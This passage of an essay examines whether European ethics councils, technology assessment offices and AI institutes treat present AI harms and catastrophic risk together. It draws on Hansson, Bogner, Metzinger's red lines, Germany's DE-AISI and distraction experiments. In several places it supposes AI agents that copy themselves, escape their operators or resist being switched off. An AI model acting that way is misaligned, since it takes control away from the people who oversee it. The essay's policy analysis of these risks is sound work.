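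Hansson's answer is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it on one condition. The exposure must belong to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them may drive too. The condition applies to both kinds of AI concern:

| | Software that flags benefit claims | An advanced AI model |
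|---|---|---|
| Who carries the risk? | Claimants, who may lose their income by mistake | Everyone, including people who never use it |
| Who gains? | Taxpayers, and claimants if payments become faster | The company and its customers, and others if it leads to new medicines, for instance |
| Who decides? | The city | Mostly the company |
| Can people refuse? | Not if they need the benefit | No |
| Is compensation possible? | Usually | Not after a global catastrophe |

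A city could meet the condition by correcting mistakes within days and by checking wealthy taxpayers as strictly as it checks the poor. An AI company would find it much harder, because a farmer with no access to the model shares the danger and may get nothing in return, while the company both decides on the risk and profits from it. In both cases people impose a risk on others who have little say and perhaps no share in the benefits. The same analysis therefore covers both, though its criterion comes from a philosopher and not from a Nordic advisory body.

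Hansson's criterion also helps with the national ambulance system, where human dignity did not settle the decision. Hansson considers the whole system of risks rather than a single exchange, so residents who take on a tiny extra risk for other callers could have no complaint if they benefit from similar arrangements elsewhere.

The criterion doesn't cover how seriously to take a danger nobody can measure. Hansson addressed this in *Great Uncertainty about Small Things* (2004), an essay on nanotechnology. He suggests checking whether an equally plausible story leads to the opposite result, and whether the harm could just as easily occur without the technology. If the worry survives both checks, it deserves more weight when the technology is new, when its effects have no limit in space or time, and when it interferes with complex systems. An AI agent that could copy itself across the internet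 would rate high on all three, which is a reason to study it even if nobody can estimate its probability. Hansson's tests are a workable start on the method Nordmann's critics needed for sorting remote possibilities.

### Häggström and the Swedish debate

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, is Sweden's best-known academic advocate of taking existential risk from AI seriously. He made the case in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) and has argued it in public ever since. Academics in Sweden disagree about this risk, as they do in English-speaking countries. In *AI Dangers: Imagined and Real* (2017), his Chalmers colleague Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin called superintelligence a remote worry and pointed to nearer ones, such as job losses.

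The clearest case of a public body engaging with Häggström came in 2018, when the European Parliament's STOA panel published *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, with essays by him and three others. One of them, the computer scientist Peter Bentley, dismissed fears of superintelligence as myths. Legislators could read both positions in one document, an opportunity most of their national colleagues did not have. But the four contributors wrote separately, and nobody had to work out which of their disagreements evidence could settle.

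No Swedish advisory body appears to have published a study of his argument. Sweden's national ethics council covers medical ethics, so the subject is outside its remit unless it affects health care. The French CCNE has much the same limit.

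## How councils reach consensus, and the charge that they depoliticise technology

Members of an ethics council have to produce one text together, unlike the four essayists in the European Parliament's booklet on fear of AI. Some scholars think that councils depoliticise technology by doing this, meaning they turn a conflict over interests or power into a question for experts or for moral reflection.

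### How the German Ethics Council writes an opinion

Under the rules of procedure of the German Ethics Council (2025), an opinion usually develops as follows:

1. **Working group.** A few members prepare the subject in closed meetings and choose a spokesperson.
2. **Evidence.** They can commission reports and invite experts, officials and associations.
3. **Draft.** The spokesperson presents a draft to the whole council, which normally meets once a month.
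4. **Vote.** Members adopt the text at the meeting, or by circulating it soon afterwards. The council generally decides by a majority of those present, but opinions have their own adoption procedure.
5. **Delivery.** The Bundestag and the government receive the opinion before the public does.

Reaching consensus takes time. The German Ethics Council began discussing genome editing at the end of 2017 and published its opinion in May 2019, according to its *Jahresbericht 2019*. Its AI opinion appeared 29 months after the Bundestag's president asked for it.

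Members who disagree have a legal right to say so in the opinion itself. By the council's rules, their names appear under the position they chose, except in rare cases, while members who abstain stay anonymous. Members who want to criticise the majority in the media should first raise the objection in the council. They may reveal how they voted but not what others said in closed session. Outsiders can therefore see members' final positions but not which ideas the working group dropped.

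Austria's Bioethics Commission, which advises the federal government, puts more pressure on its members to agree. Its chair, Christiane Druml, described the rules at a joint meeting recorded in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Wie funktionieren Ethikräte?* (2022). The commission must seek the widest possible consensus, decide by majority, forbid abstention and publish every dissent. Petra Bahr, a member of the German council, said at the same meeting that members work hard for consensus and that the finished text doesn't always show it.

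### Brain death and machine understanding

In 2015 the German Ethics Council published a divided opinion on brain death and organ donation. Christiane Woopen, then its chair, explained the division to the Rheinisches Ärzteblatt, a regional medical journal. The majority held that a person whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead. A minority rejected this but still accepted brain death as the point after which surgeons may remove organs.

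The members agreed on what doctors may do but disagreed on the basic question of whether the donor is still alive. Legislators could keep the existing criterion for removing organs, and a family deciding about a donation could read the arguments on both sides.

Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The AI opinion also contains one. Members agreed that responsibility stays with people but disagreed about whether software could ever genuinely understand anything, and they recorded that disagreement in a footnote. The disagreement hardly matters for welfare software, because members on either side can want a caseworker to check the result.

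The Deutscher Ethikrat (2024) later said that opinion focused mainly on decision-support software. If the council had also covered AI that outperforms people at everything, its members could have published opposing views on how capable machines can become, as they did on brain death.

### Bogner on ethicisation

Alexander Bogner, a sociologist at ITA in Vienna, has studied how members of ethics councils deal with such disagreements. *Die Ethisierung von Technikkonflikten* (Bogner, 2011) examines the *ethicisation* of conflicts about technology, in which people come to treat a dispute as an ethical question on which experts may reasonably differ. Earlier disputes might have been about who profits and who bears the risk.

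Bogner presented the idea to the German Ethics Council in 2016, and in his slides, *Grenzen ethischer Deliberation* (Bogner, 2016), he contrasted ethicisation with moralisation. People who moralise assume that their own values are the only true ones, so the conflict escalates. People who ethicise expect disagreement, try to understand each other and accept temporary agreements. In the AI debate, someone who calls the staff of an AI company reckless is moralising, while someone who says that people may reasonably accept different levels of risk is ethicising.

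Bogner counts ethicisation as a mark of good ethics advice, because a council that respects moral pluralism should not pretend that only one answer is possible. His research on national ethics councils describes members who try to win their opponents over instead of defeating them. But he thinks this pragmatism leads councils to push fundamental questions aside. One member of Germany's former National Ethics Council told him that the doctors had their own territory and the lawyers a very strong position, while everyone treated the ethical questions at the level of thoughtful common sense.

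Bogner also worries about who takes part. According to *How to manage technology controversies?* (Bogner, 2013), disputes about newer technologies such as nanotechnology take place mostly among expert panels and scientists, and much less in public. By 2016 he was asking whether ethics councils might become a kind of "ethics TÜV", a reference to the German organisations that inspect cars and machines.

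The concept of ethicisation only partly fits the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, because the two camps disagree about facts as well as values. A council that treats the dispute as only a difference in values may respect both views without asking which one the evidence supports.

### Ethics as a way to manage controversy

Sheila Jasanoff, an American scholar of science and technology studies, makes a more political criticism, that ethical opinions are used to defuse conflicts over values. Casiraghi adopts her term for this, "neutralising". In the 1990s the European Commission wanted a competitive biotechnology industry, while many citizens and some governments objected. Opposition to some genetic engineering was strong in Germany and weaker in Britain. Consulting ethics advisers let the Commission address values without reopening negotiations between the member states. In 1992 a Green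 member of the European Parliament wrote that many public-interest groups saw the advisers as a "tranquilizer pill for public opinion".

*Ethics as a tool of value denial* describes two ways ethics expertise can depoliticise technology. Ethics experts claim to use objective knowledge and universal methods, which makes the proposals they examine look technical. Politicians who fear protests can also consult the experts instead of opening the question to the public.

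The Gen-ethisches Netzwerk suspects something similar in German stem-cell policy. Researchers could import embryonic stem cells only if the cells had been obtained before a cut-off date, which the Bundestag moved in 2008. The group infers that the preceding ethical discussion was meant to prepare the change. That is possible, but the order of events is weak evidence of intent, because legislators also tend to hold discussions before making well-justified changes to a law.

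Casiraghi uses the word "ethification" for the spread of ethical language and ethics bodies in technology policy, and compares AI ethics with four earlier approaches:

| Approach | Beginnings | What its supporters wanted to fix | Problems in Casiraghi's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | United States, 1970s; EU, 1991 | Research scandals in the US; public distrust of EU technology policy | A few principles replace debate about ends |
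| Technology assessment | United States, 1972; Europe, 1980s | Legislators' lack of expertise | Marginal influence in the EU; advice that cannot be fully neutral |
| Research on ethical, legal and social aspects | US Human Genome Project; EU, 1994 | Too much reliance on a narrow circle of experts | Unequal power limits what participants can change |
| Responsible research and innovation | EU, about 2011 | Ethical research that started late and left out industry | A vague idea, with much the same problems as its predecessor |

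AI ethics has inherited more from bioethics than from any other field. An American commission on research with human subjects cut an early list of seven principles to three after one member complained that the list was too long and not crisp enough. Short lists are easy to use, but Casiraghi objects that they direct attention to how to design a system and away from whether to build it at all.

If Casiraghi is right, the problem affects debates about both AI harms and catastrophic risk. Critics of facial recognition ask whether the police should have it at all, however accurate it becomes, and safety researchers ask whether anyone should build a system more capable than its operators. A committee that only discusses how to build technology well will disappoint both groups, and its members may appear to agree because they have left out the question of whether to build or use the technology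 at all.

### What the councils can reply

The councils' first reply is that they publish dissent. The brain death opinion shows that this is more than a formality. But a right to dissent works best for positions the draft already discusses. A member who thinks the draft has missed a subject would have to write the missing chapter alone, at the end of a two-year process.

The councils also point out that parliaments still decide. In 2011 the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) split over whether couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease should be allowed to have embryos tested before pregnancy. Thirteen members wanted to allow the tests within limits and eleven wanted a ban. According to the council, the president of the Bundestag nevertheless thanked it for an extremely important document in which legislators could find all the relevant information. The divided opinion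 gave both sides better material for the debate that followed in the Bundestag, which then allowed the tests in narrow circumstances.

The constitutional lawyer Christoph Möllers told the council at the 2016 session, recorded in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Ethikberatung und öffentliche Verantwortung* (2016), that the principle of democracy rules out giving such a body power to decide. But he thought parliaments set up these councils because they feel overburdened and doubt that people will accept their decisions. Such a parliament may welcome an opinion that lets it avoid a debate, even though it keeps the final vote.

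Möllers also advised the council to interpret its mandate narrowly, since specific advice is more convincing. This is a serious objection to relying on a general mandate for AI. A council that tries to cover everything from biased software to human extinction may have nothing precise to say. But if every advisory body follows his advice, no one will examine a danger that falls outside all their specialities.

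Another reply is that open conflict can block action. From the late 1990s the EU approved no new genetically modified crops for about five years, largely because its member states could not agree. That deadlock suited opponents of the crops, but one over AI would work against people worried about the technology, because companies could release most systems without anyone's approval while politicians argued about the rules. However, politicians can also reach a decision without consensus, by disagreeing openly and then taking a majority vote.

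### The EU expert group and its red lines

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI is a good test of the critique because it published both a draft and a final text. The Commission set it up in June 2018 with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group was temporary and dealt only with AI, so it can show how drafting by consensus affects a text, but not the effect of a general mandate.

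The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was a member, described his experience in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He and a machine-learning specialist from the retailer Zalando had to draw up red lines, things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

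Metzinger writes that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, gently asked whether the group could take out the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on removing the term "red lines". According to Metzinger, the group deleted three of the red lines and weakened the rest. He called the guidelines lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague, and complained that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He still thought the guidelines were the best basis for discussion available anywhere.

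This account comes from a participant who had lost the argument, but the published texts support much of it. The draft of December 2018 already used the phrase "critical concerns", and the group invited the public to comment on them. The final version of April 2019 kept a list of critical concerns near the end, covering tracking people, AI that hides what it is, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons and longer-term concerns. Casiraghi therefore slightly overstates the change when he writes that the section on red lines disappeared.

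The treatment of longer-term concerns changed most. In the main text of the draft, the group gave artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision as examples. At the time, it considered them very unlikely but potentially very harmful, and it wanted more resources for reducing the uncertainty. In the final guidelines, the group gave such examples only in a footnote, where it added that many people consider them unrealistic. It kept a mention of "black swans" and a call for regular assessment in the main text. The German Ethics Council later put its definition of the singularity in a footnote too.

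The guidelines still discussed citizen scoring in their main text, but set conditions on it where Metzinger had wanted a prohibition. In June 2019 the same expert group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act now prohibits some kinds of social scoring. So the guidelines did not permanently neutralise this conflict.

The most interesting red line to be dropped was the one against AI that people can no longer understand and control. It would have covered both an opaque system that stops someone's benefits and an agent that escapes its operators, for much the same reason. The guidelines replaced it with requirements for human oversight and a checklist for developers, which includes a question about a stop button. Casiraghi notes that the group later invited organisations working on AI to test and comment on this checklist, but not on the principles behind it. The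 AI Act's duties for the most capable models go further than a checklist, though they don't amount to a red line.

### A paper that did not need a compromise

Metzinger had already helped to write a text that kept the concerns together. He was one of the six authors of the 2015 discussion paper for a foundation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. Mannino and colleagues arranged the paper by time:

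- **Present systems.** A credit algorithm may discriminate against some groups although nobody programmed it to. Interacting programs can also fail together, as in the American stock market crash of 2010, when some shares briefly lost more than 90% of their value.
- **The next decades.** Automation could cause mass unemployment. The paper cites an estimate that 47% of American jobs would probably be automatable within 10 to 20 years, and suggests examining a basic income.
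- **This century.** AI might surpass people as far as people surpass chimpanzees, with goals that threaten humanity. Machines might also become conscious and able to suffer.

They proposed six measures. One would require manufacturers to invest more in safety and to make their systems predictable, transparent and hard to manipulate. They took these requirements from four principles by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI safety. Under these principles, responsible experts should also have enough time to react and intervene when a system malfunctions. The principles apply equally to a bank's credit software and a much more powerful system. Other measures include research funding for AI risks, international cooperation modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and ethics committees to supervise experiments on brain-like AI that would probably be able to suffer.

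Mannino and colleagues did not ask for a ban on all risky AI research. They thought a ban would be impractical and would drive the work to countries with lower safety standards. In this respect, their 2015 paper is milder than the red lines Metzinger later wanted.

The paper is broader than the expert group's guidelines and far more direct about the largest dangers. But its six authors chose to write together, and no company or government had to accept the text. This suggests that a shared outlook makes it easier to connect present and future risks. A pluralist council lacks that advantage, but its advice is more likely to persuade people with differing views.

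### Does consensus soften both concerns equally?

In the expert group's guidelines it did not. Members who disagree about how harmful citizen scoring is can agree to allow it only where it is justified and proportionate, but there is no obvious middle position on whether AI could ever escape control. If half the group thinks that danger is imaginary, even a cautious rule will seem absurd to them, so a footnote is a natural compromise. Present harms also have victims who can complain and organisations that will resume campaigning after a weak text is published.

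The German Ethics Council's biosecurity opinion is evidence that seeking consensus does not always lead councils to neglect catastrophic risk. Its members disagreed about how real the danger was, but they could not treat it as a minor issue because the government had asked them about it. Seeking consensus seems to lead councils to neglect catastrophic risk mainly when they can choose whether to discuss it.

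A council may lack rival camps because its members argued through their disagreement and found measures that both sides support, or because nobody raised the disagreement, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. Disengagement can be worse than an open quarrel, because a legislator cannot tell from a unanimous text that serious people disagree about what it leaves out.

A council could treat loss of control over AI as the German council treated brain death. Members would set out two named positions on whether the danger is realistic and state what evidence would change their minds. They could then agree on measures that make sense under either position, such as recording what AI agents do and testing whether operators can stop them.

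## Whether these bodies have kept the two concerns together

Several of Europe's advisory bodies haven't taken up loss of control over AI, and they can't publish opposing positions on it until they do. The table shows whether each body meets the three tests: taking up both present harms and catastrophic AI risks, analysing them together, and justifying a measure by both.

| Body | Mandate | Same body | Same analysis | Same remedies |
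|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Council | General | No | No | Partly: backup infrastructure |
| TAB (Germany) | General | Yes, for misuse | Partly: fair access to biological AI | No |
| ITAS project (Germany) | General, research only | Yes | Partly: systemic risk as a link | No |
| OPECST (France) | General | Yes | No | No |
| Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) | General | Yes, briefly | Yes, briefly | Partly: power to withdraw applications |
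| ITA (Austria) | General | Yes, in separate notes | No | No |
| Norwegian Board of Technology | General | No | No | No |
| Committee for the Future (Finland) | General | Partly | Partly: chains of suppliers | Partly: general preparedness |
| Data Ethics Council (Denmark) | Digital only | No | No | No |
| Data Ethics Commission (Germany) | Digital only | No | No | No |
| EU expert group on AI | AI only | Yes, mostly in its draft | No | No |

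No body clearly passes all three tests. The Rathenau Instituut comes closest, in a few pages of one report. Bodies with a general mandate range from that near-pass to failing every test, so the mandate alone can't explain the results. The three bodies with narrower mandates did somewhat worse, but three is a very small sample, and two of them were temporary.

A body with a general mandate can accept an awkward question, as TAB did on AI and biological weapons, but only if someone raises it.

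### The same quarrel in German

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from real problems is easy to find in Germany, though one might expect it to be rare if the country's advisory bodies had kept the two concerns together. In December 2023 the Science Media Center Germany, which organises expert briefings for journalists, held one on general AI and alignment. In the transcript, *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the moderator recalls that people had often made this objection after that year's open letters, saying that vague talk about the future concealed biased systems, badly treated data workers and the market power of a few companies. He thought the debate had matured enough to discuss superintelligence without that reproach.

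One of the panellists, Jessica Heesen, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, said that OpenAI imagines a malicious superintelligence and then conveniently supplies the tools against it, which she called a great marketing gag. She saw no connection between this work and the established research on fairness, accountability and transparency. In her view, treating alignment as a problem for machine learning leaves out the political question of whom an application benefits and whom it harms.

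The other panellists are harder to place in a camp. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen University, wanted to ban research aimed at creating general AI, because he believed society was not ready to handle it responsibly. That is a much stronger demand than the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023. Yet he agreed with Heesen that the right question about alignment is whose values count. He also thought that part of the danger already existed, because people credit systems such as ChatGPT with abilities the systems lack. Marcus Liwicki of Luleå University of Technology explained alignment with an example from AI ethics. He said that earlier versions of ChatGPT had favoured Americans over some Africans, and that human feedback during training was a way to correct such biases.

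The views of these four people show that the arguments of both camps were present in Germany, and that a German researcher could hold some of each. But four people invited by a press office are not enough to establish how common each view is.

The Leopoldina academy published a less conciliatory paper the next year. In *Generative KI*, Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg (2024) urge readers not to let "sham debates" distract them from real and pressing dangers. Their examples include the singularity, the end of humanity through AI, the collapse of the labour market and the supposed consciousness of chatbots. The paper belongs to a discussion series and gives its authors' views, not the academy's. But its first author, Judith Simon, is one of the two spokespeople for the German Ethics Council's AI opinion, so at least one influential member of the council has made the distraction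 argument in print. A paper from 2024 cannot prove what she argued while the opinion was being drafted.

Simon and colleagues support their dismissal by observing that AI systems so far have neither understanding nor consciousness. Like the council's opinion, this leaves open whether people can stop a capable system that has neither. Simon and colleagues also warn that many products now rely invisibly on the same few models, so one error or bias can spread through all of them. They consider the loss of control most serious when a person has no way to change an AI system's decision. Both points apply to a rejected loan and to a failing power grid, so they could support a common analysis, but the paper does not extend them to catastrophes.

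Karl von Wendt, who writes novels and a blog about AI risks, says in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?*, a 2024 interview in the journal TATuP, that existential risk is high on the political agenda in Britain and the United States but that hardly anyone in Germany takes it seriously. Reinhard Heil, who led the research on uncontrollable AI at ITAS, objects that TA researchers, the German Ethics Council and campaign groups have studied AI risks intensively, but he concedes that uncontrollable AI has received less attention.

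Heil also mentions the columnist Sascha Lobo, who argues that AI companies benefit when people worry about speculative risks instead of present ones. Von Wendt calls it arrogant of Lobo to describe the scientists who warn of extinction as "useful idiots". He would rather discuss the arguments than the motives. He compares AI to a builder whose client struggles to say exactly what she wants. The builder also has interests of his own, and some defects appear only years later. Von Wendt expects all three problems to be worse with AI, because people understand it less well than they understand a builder and cannot sue it.

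He ends by asking for research into the conditions under which AI becomes uncontrollable. A year later, ITAS put a study of almost exactly that question out to tender. Nothing shows that the interview led to the tender, but together they are a modest example of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, because a sceptical TA researcher asked an advocate for his reasons and the researcher's institute then tried to have such reasons checked.

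The German debate can look more united than it is because one side holds most of the official posts. Simon helped write the national council's opinion, while von Wendt wrote a blog.

### Britain and the United States

Britain has a comparable institution in its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which has advised legislators on all areas of science and technology since 1989. It also has the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body founded in 1991. Even so, the split between the two concerns is strong there. *Big bang, low bar* notes that in 2023, the year of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the editors of the London-based journal *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

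The Nuffield Council is weak evidence against the claim because, like the French CCNE, it works mainly on biology and medicine. POST is stronger evidence. Its existence contradicts the strong version of the claim, that an office with a general mandate prevents a country's debate from splitting. It doesn't contradict the weaker version, that staff inside such an office treat the two concerns together regardless of what newspapers and universities do. Checking the weaker version would require applying the three tests to POST's briefings on AI.

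The United States and Britain had the same bitter dispute over AI, although Congress had closed its technology assessment office in 1995 and Britain had kept its office. Both countries have frontier laboratories, which develop the most capable AI models, and well-established AI safety groups. These are a better candidate for the cause than the lack of an office.

### Late arrival, little money and few laboratories

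Germany may have had less to argue about. A discussion paper that Metzinger helped to write had brought the ideas of AI safety to German readers by 2015, but organised lobbying came much later. KIRA, a centre for research on AI risks and impacts, entered its campaign for a national AI security institute in the Bundestag's lobby register in March 2025, according to its *AI Security Institute* (2025). Critics of AI safety have few opponents in Germany until groups like this compete for officials' time.

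Funding is a second possible explanation. If the divide is partly a struggle over money, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue, it should be milder where there is little dedicated funding to win. The German research ministry funded both halves of the ITAS project on systemic and existential risks, so neither team gained by discrediting the other. This resulted from how the ministry funded the research, and a ministry could fund specialised institutes the same way.

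Continental Europe's shortage of frontier laboratories may matter too. In the United States and Britain, people who warn of extinction often work for, or take money from, companies that build the technology. This makes the warnings look self-serving and gives critics a target in their own country. German critics direct the same suspicion at OpenAI, a foreign company. France falls in between. It has Mistral, which develops large general-purpose models, and OPECST's rapporteurs took sides more openly than any of the German bodies did, but one country is not enough to establish a pattern.

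Comparing Germany with Britain cannot separate these explanations, because the two countries differ in all three respects. Timing is more informative. If the calm in Germany depended on the late arrival of AI safety, conflict or a division of labour should appear as safety groups gain influence. This has begun to happen in the debate over a German AI security institute.

### Where catastrophic risk goes instead

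On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create such an institute, known as DE-AISI. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that the issue attracted wider attention during a debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos against the German financial system. Fear of a specific attack thus helped put frontier AI on the government's agenda, as the bird flu experiments had done for biosecurity.

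The institute is still small and provisional. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe it as a virtual organisation that draws on staff at the Federal Office for Information Security, which handles security, and the Federal Network Agency, which handles safety. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August. It will test advanced models and advise the government, but it has no regulatory powers. In late October the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

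Even this institute may not cover loss of control. Pralle and colleagues read the founding decision as referring mainly to cybersecurity. Outside proposals would add loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The government has promised to broaden the institute's work in a second phase but has not said exactly how far.

In its press statement, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) asked for the institute to focus on new systemic risks to Germany's security and sovereignty. It wanted AI ethics, data protection, and the rights of workers and consumers left to other bodies, which it said already deal with them competently. There is a practical case for this, since a small group of expert testers can't do everything, but it would make it official policy to handle the two concerns separately.

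The choice of the Federal Network Agency could work against this separation. If the agency's staff remain involved, people who see complaints about ordinary AI products could work alongside people who test the most capable models. But interest groups want the institute kept distinct from regulatory authorities, including this agency, so that AI companies will cooperate with the testers.

Support for the institute also extends beyond people who expect general AI soon. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, an expert at the 2023 briefing, said he did not expect general AI in the foreseeable future. He later helped write a detailed concept for a German institute, according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*. Kevin Baum, a co-author of the concept, wants the institute to connect existing authorities, researchers and companies rather than become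 another separate centre.

France moved earlier, creating a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025 as a network of existing public bodies. By August 2026 the German institute was in contact with it. The Netherlands took part in the November 2024 launch of the international network of such institutes only through the EU, but it has campaign groups that deal directly with catastrophic AI risk, including the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam and PauseAI, which began in Utrecht.

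Legislators can also raise present and future concerns together through parliamentary questions, without consulting an advisory body. Before the Dutch senator asked about loss of control after the Hugging Face attack, the far-right AfD, at the other end of the political spectrum, had asked the German government about autonomous behaviour by AI systems, the supervision of safety research and ethical standards. The government replied in July 2025 in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Bundesregierung, 2025).

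### An industry association calls for preparedness

In July 2026 the most urgent German warning about general AI came from the association Bitkom. *Make AGI preparedness a national priority* argues that AI equal to people at almost all cognitive tasks could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. It relies on surveys of researchers, statements by leading figures, a forecasting platform's median date of early 2033, and trends in computing and software. Bitkom complains that this prospect has barely featured in German politics. Von Wendt had said the same about existential risk two years earlier.

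Bitkom lists loss of control over misaligned systems among the dangers, together with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass manipulation. Its six recommendations are mostly about something else:

- simpler rules for building data centres
- better conditions for venture capital
- easier access to data, including a reform of EU data protection law
- more public spending on AI
- more skilled workers
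- more AI expertise in government.

Only the last has much to do with preventing a catastrophe. It includes at least €100 million to start the security institute and €75 million a year after that. Bitkom points out that Britain's institute has more than 100 technical staff, and that British officials estimate another 150 or more people in the government work only on AI policy.

The paper gives AI ethics researchers some reason for their suspicion. The association warns about a momentous technology and then asks for looser data protection, one of the main legal safeguards against present harms. The forecast could still be right, and the association openly says that its measures would help German industry even if general AI arrived late. But it matters who raises the alarm, because a TA office without member companies could examine the same forecast and reach different conclusions about what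 to do.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

The distraction argument is partly a claim about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

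In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

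The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms rose by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

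In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the many outcomes tested (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The evidence against distraction is therefore good, at least for what people say straight after reading a few headlines.

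We can learn much less about institutions from these experiments. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but an office such as TAB has to choose between topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants were also all American or British, and both kinds of warning were already familiar in those countries.

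People who worry about catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Most of the team work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI, so they have a stake in finding messages that work. Still, their results and the Zurich experiments suggest that the public does not see the two concerns as competing.

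### Telling integration from neglect

A body without rival camps may have settled the dispute or only avoided it. Finding out which would require comparing bodies that were all asked the same question.

Suppose four parliaments each ask for a study of AI agents that resist being switched off. Two ask an office with a general mandate, and two ask a specialised AI institute. In each pair, one country has strong, well-funded safety groups and the other has almost none. If a general mandate keeps the two concerns together, both offices should connect the agents to everyday failures, such as benefits software that caseworkers can't overrule, and the institutes should do so less often. If the lack of conflict instead comes from a lack of rival groups, the presence of safety groups should matter more than the type of body, and the office in the country with strong groups should produce a more divided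 report than the other office.

No one is likely to arrange this, but an easier version is possible with existing work. POST and TAB have similar mandates but work amid very different national debates, so a researcher could apply the three tests to everything both have published on AI. If POST's briefings connected present and catastrophic harms as often as TAB's reports, despite the more heated dispute in Britain, that would be the best evidence so far that the type of office matters.

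TAB's new project on AI agents will allow a second comparison, between its work before and after safety groups became established in Germany. The researchers will finish it while DE-AISI is growing and after agents have attacked a real company. They could treat an agent paying the wrong bill and an agent breaking into other people's computers as failures of the same controls, or leave the break-ins to DE-AISI.
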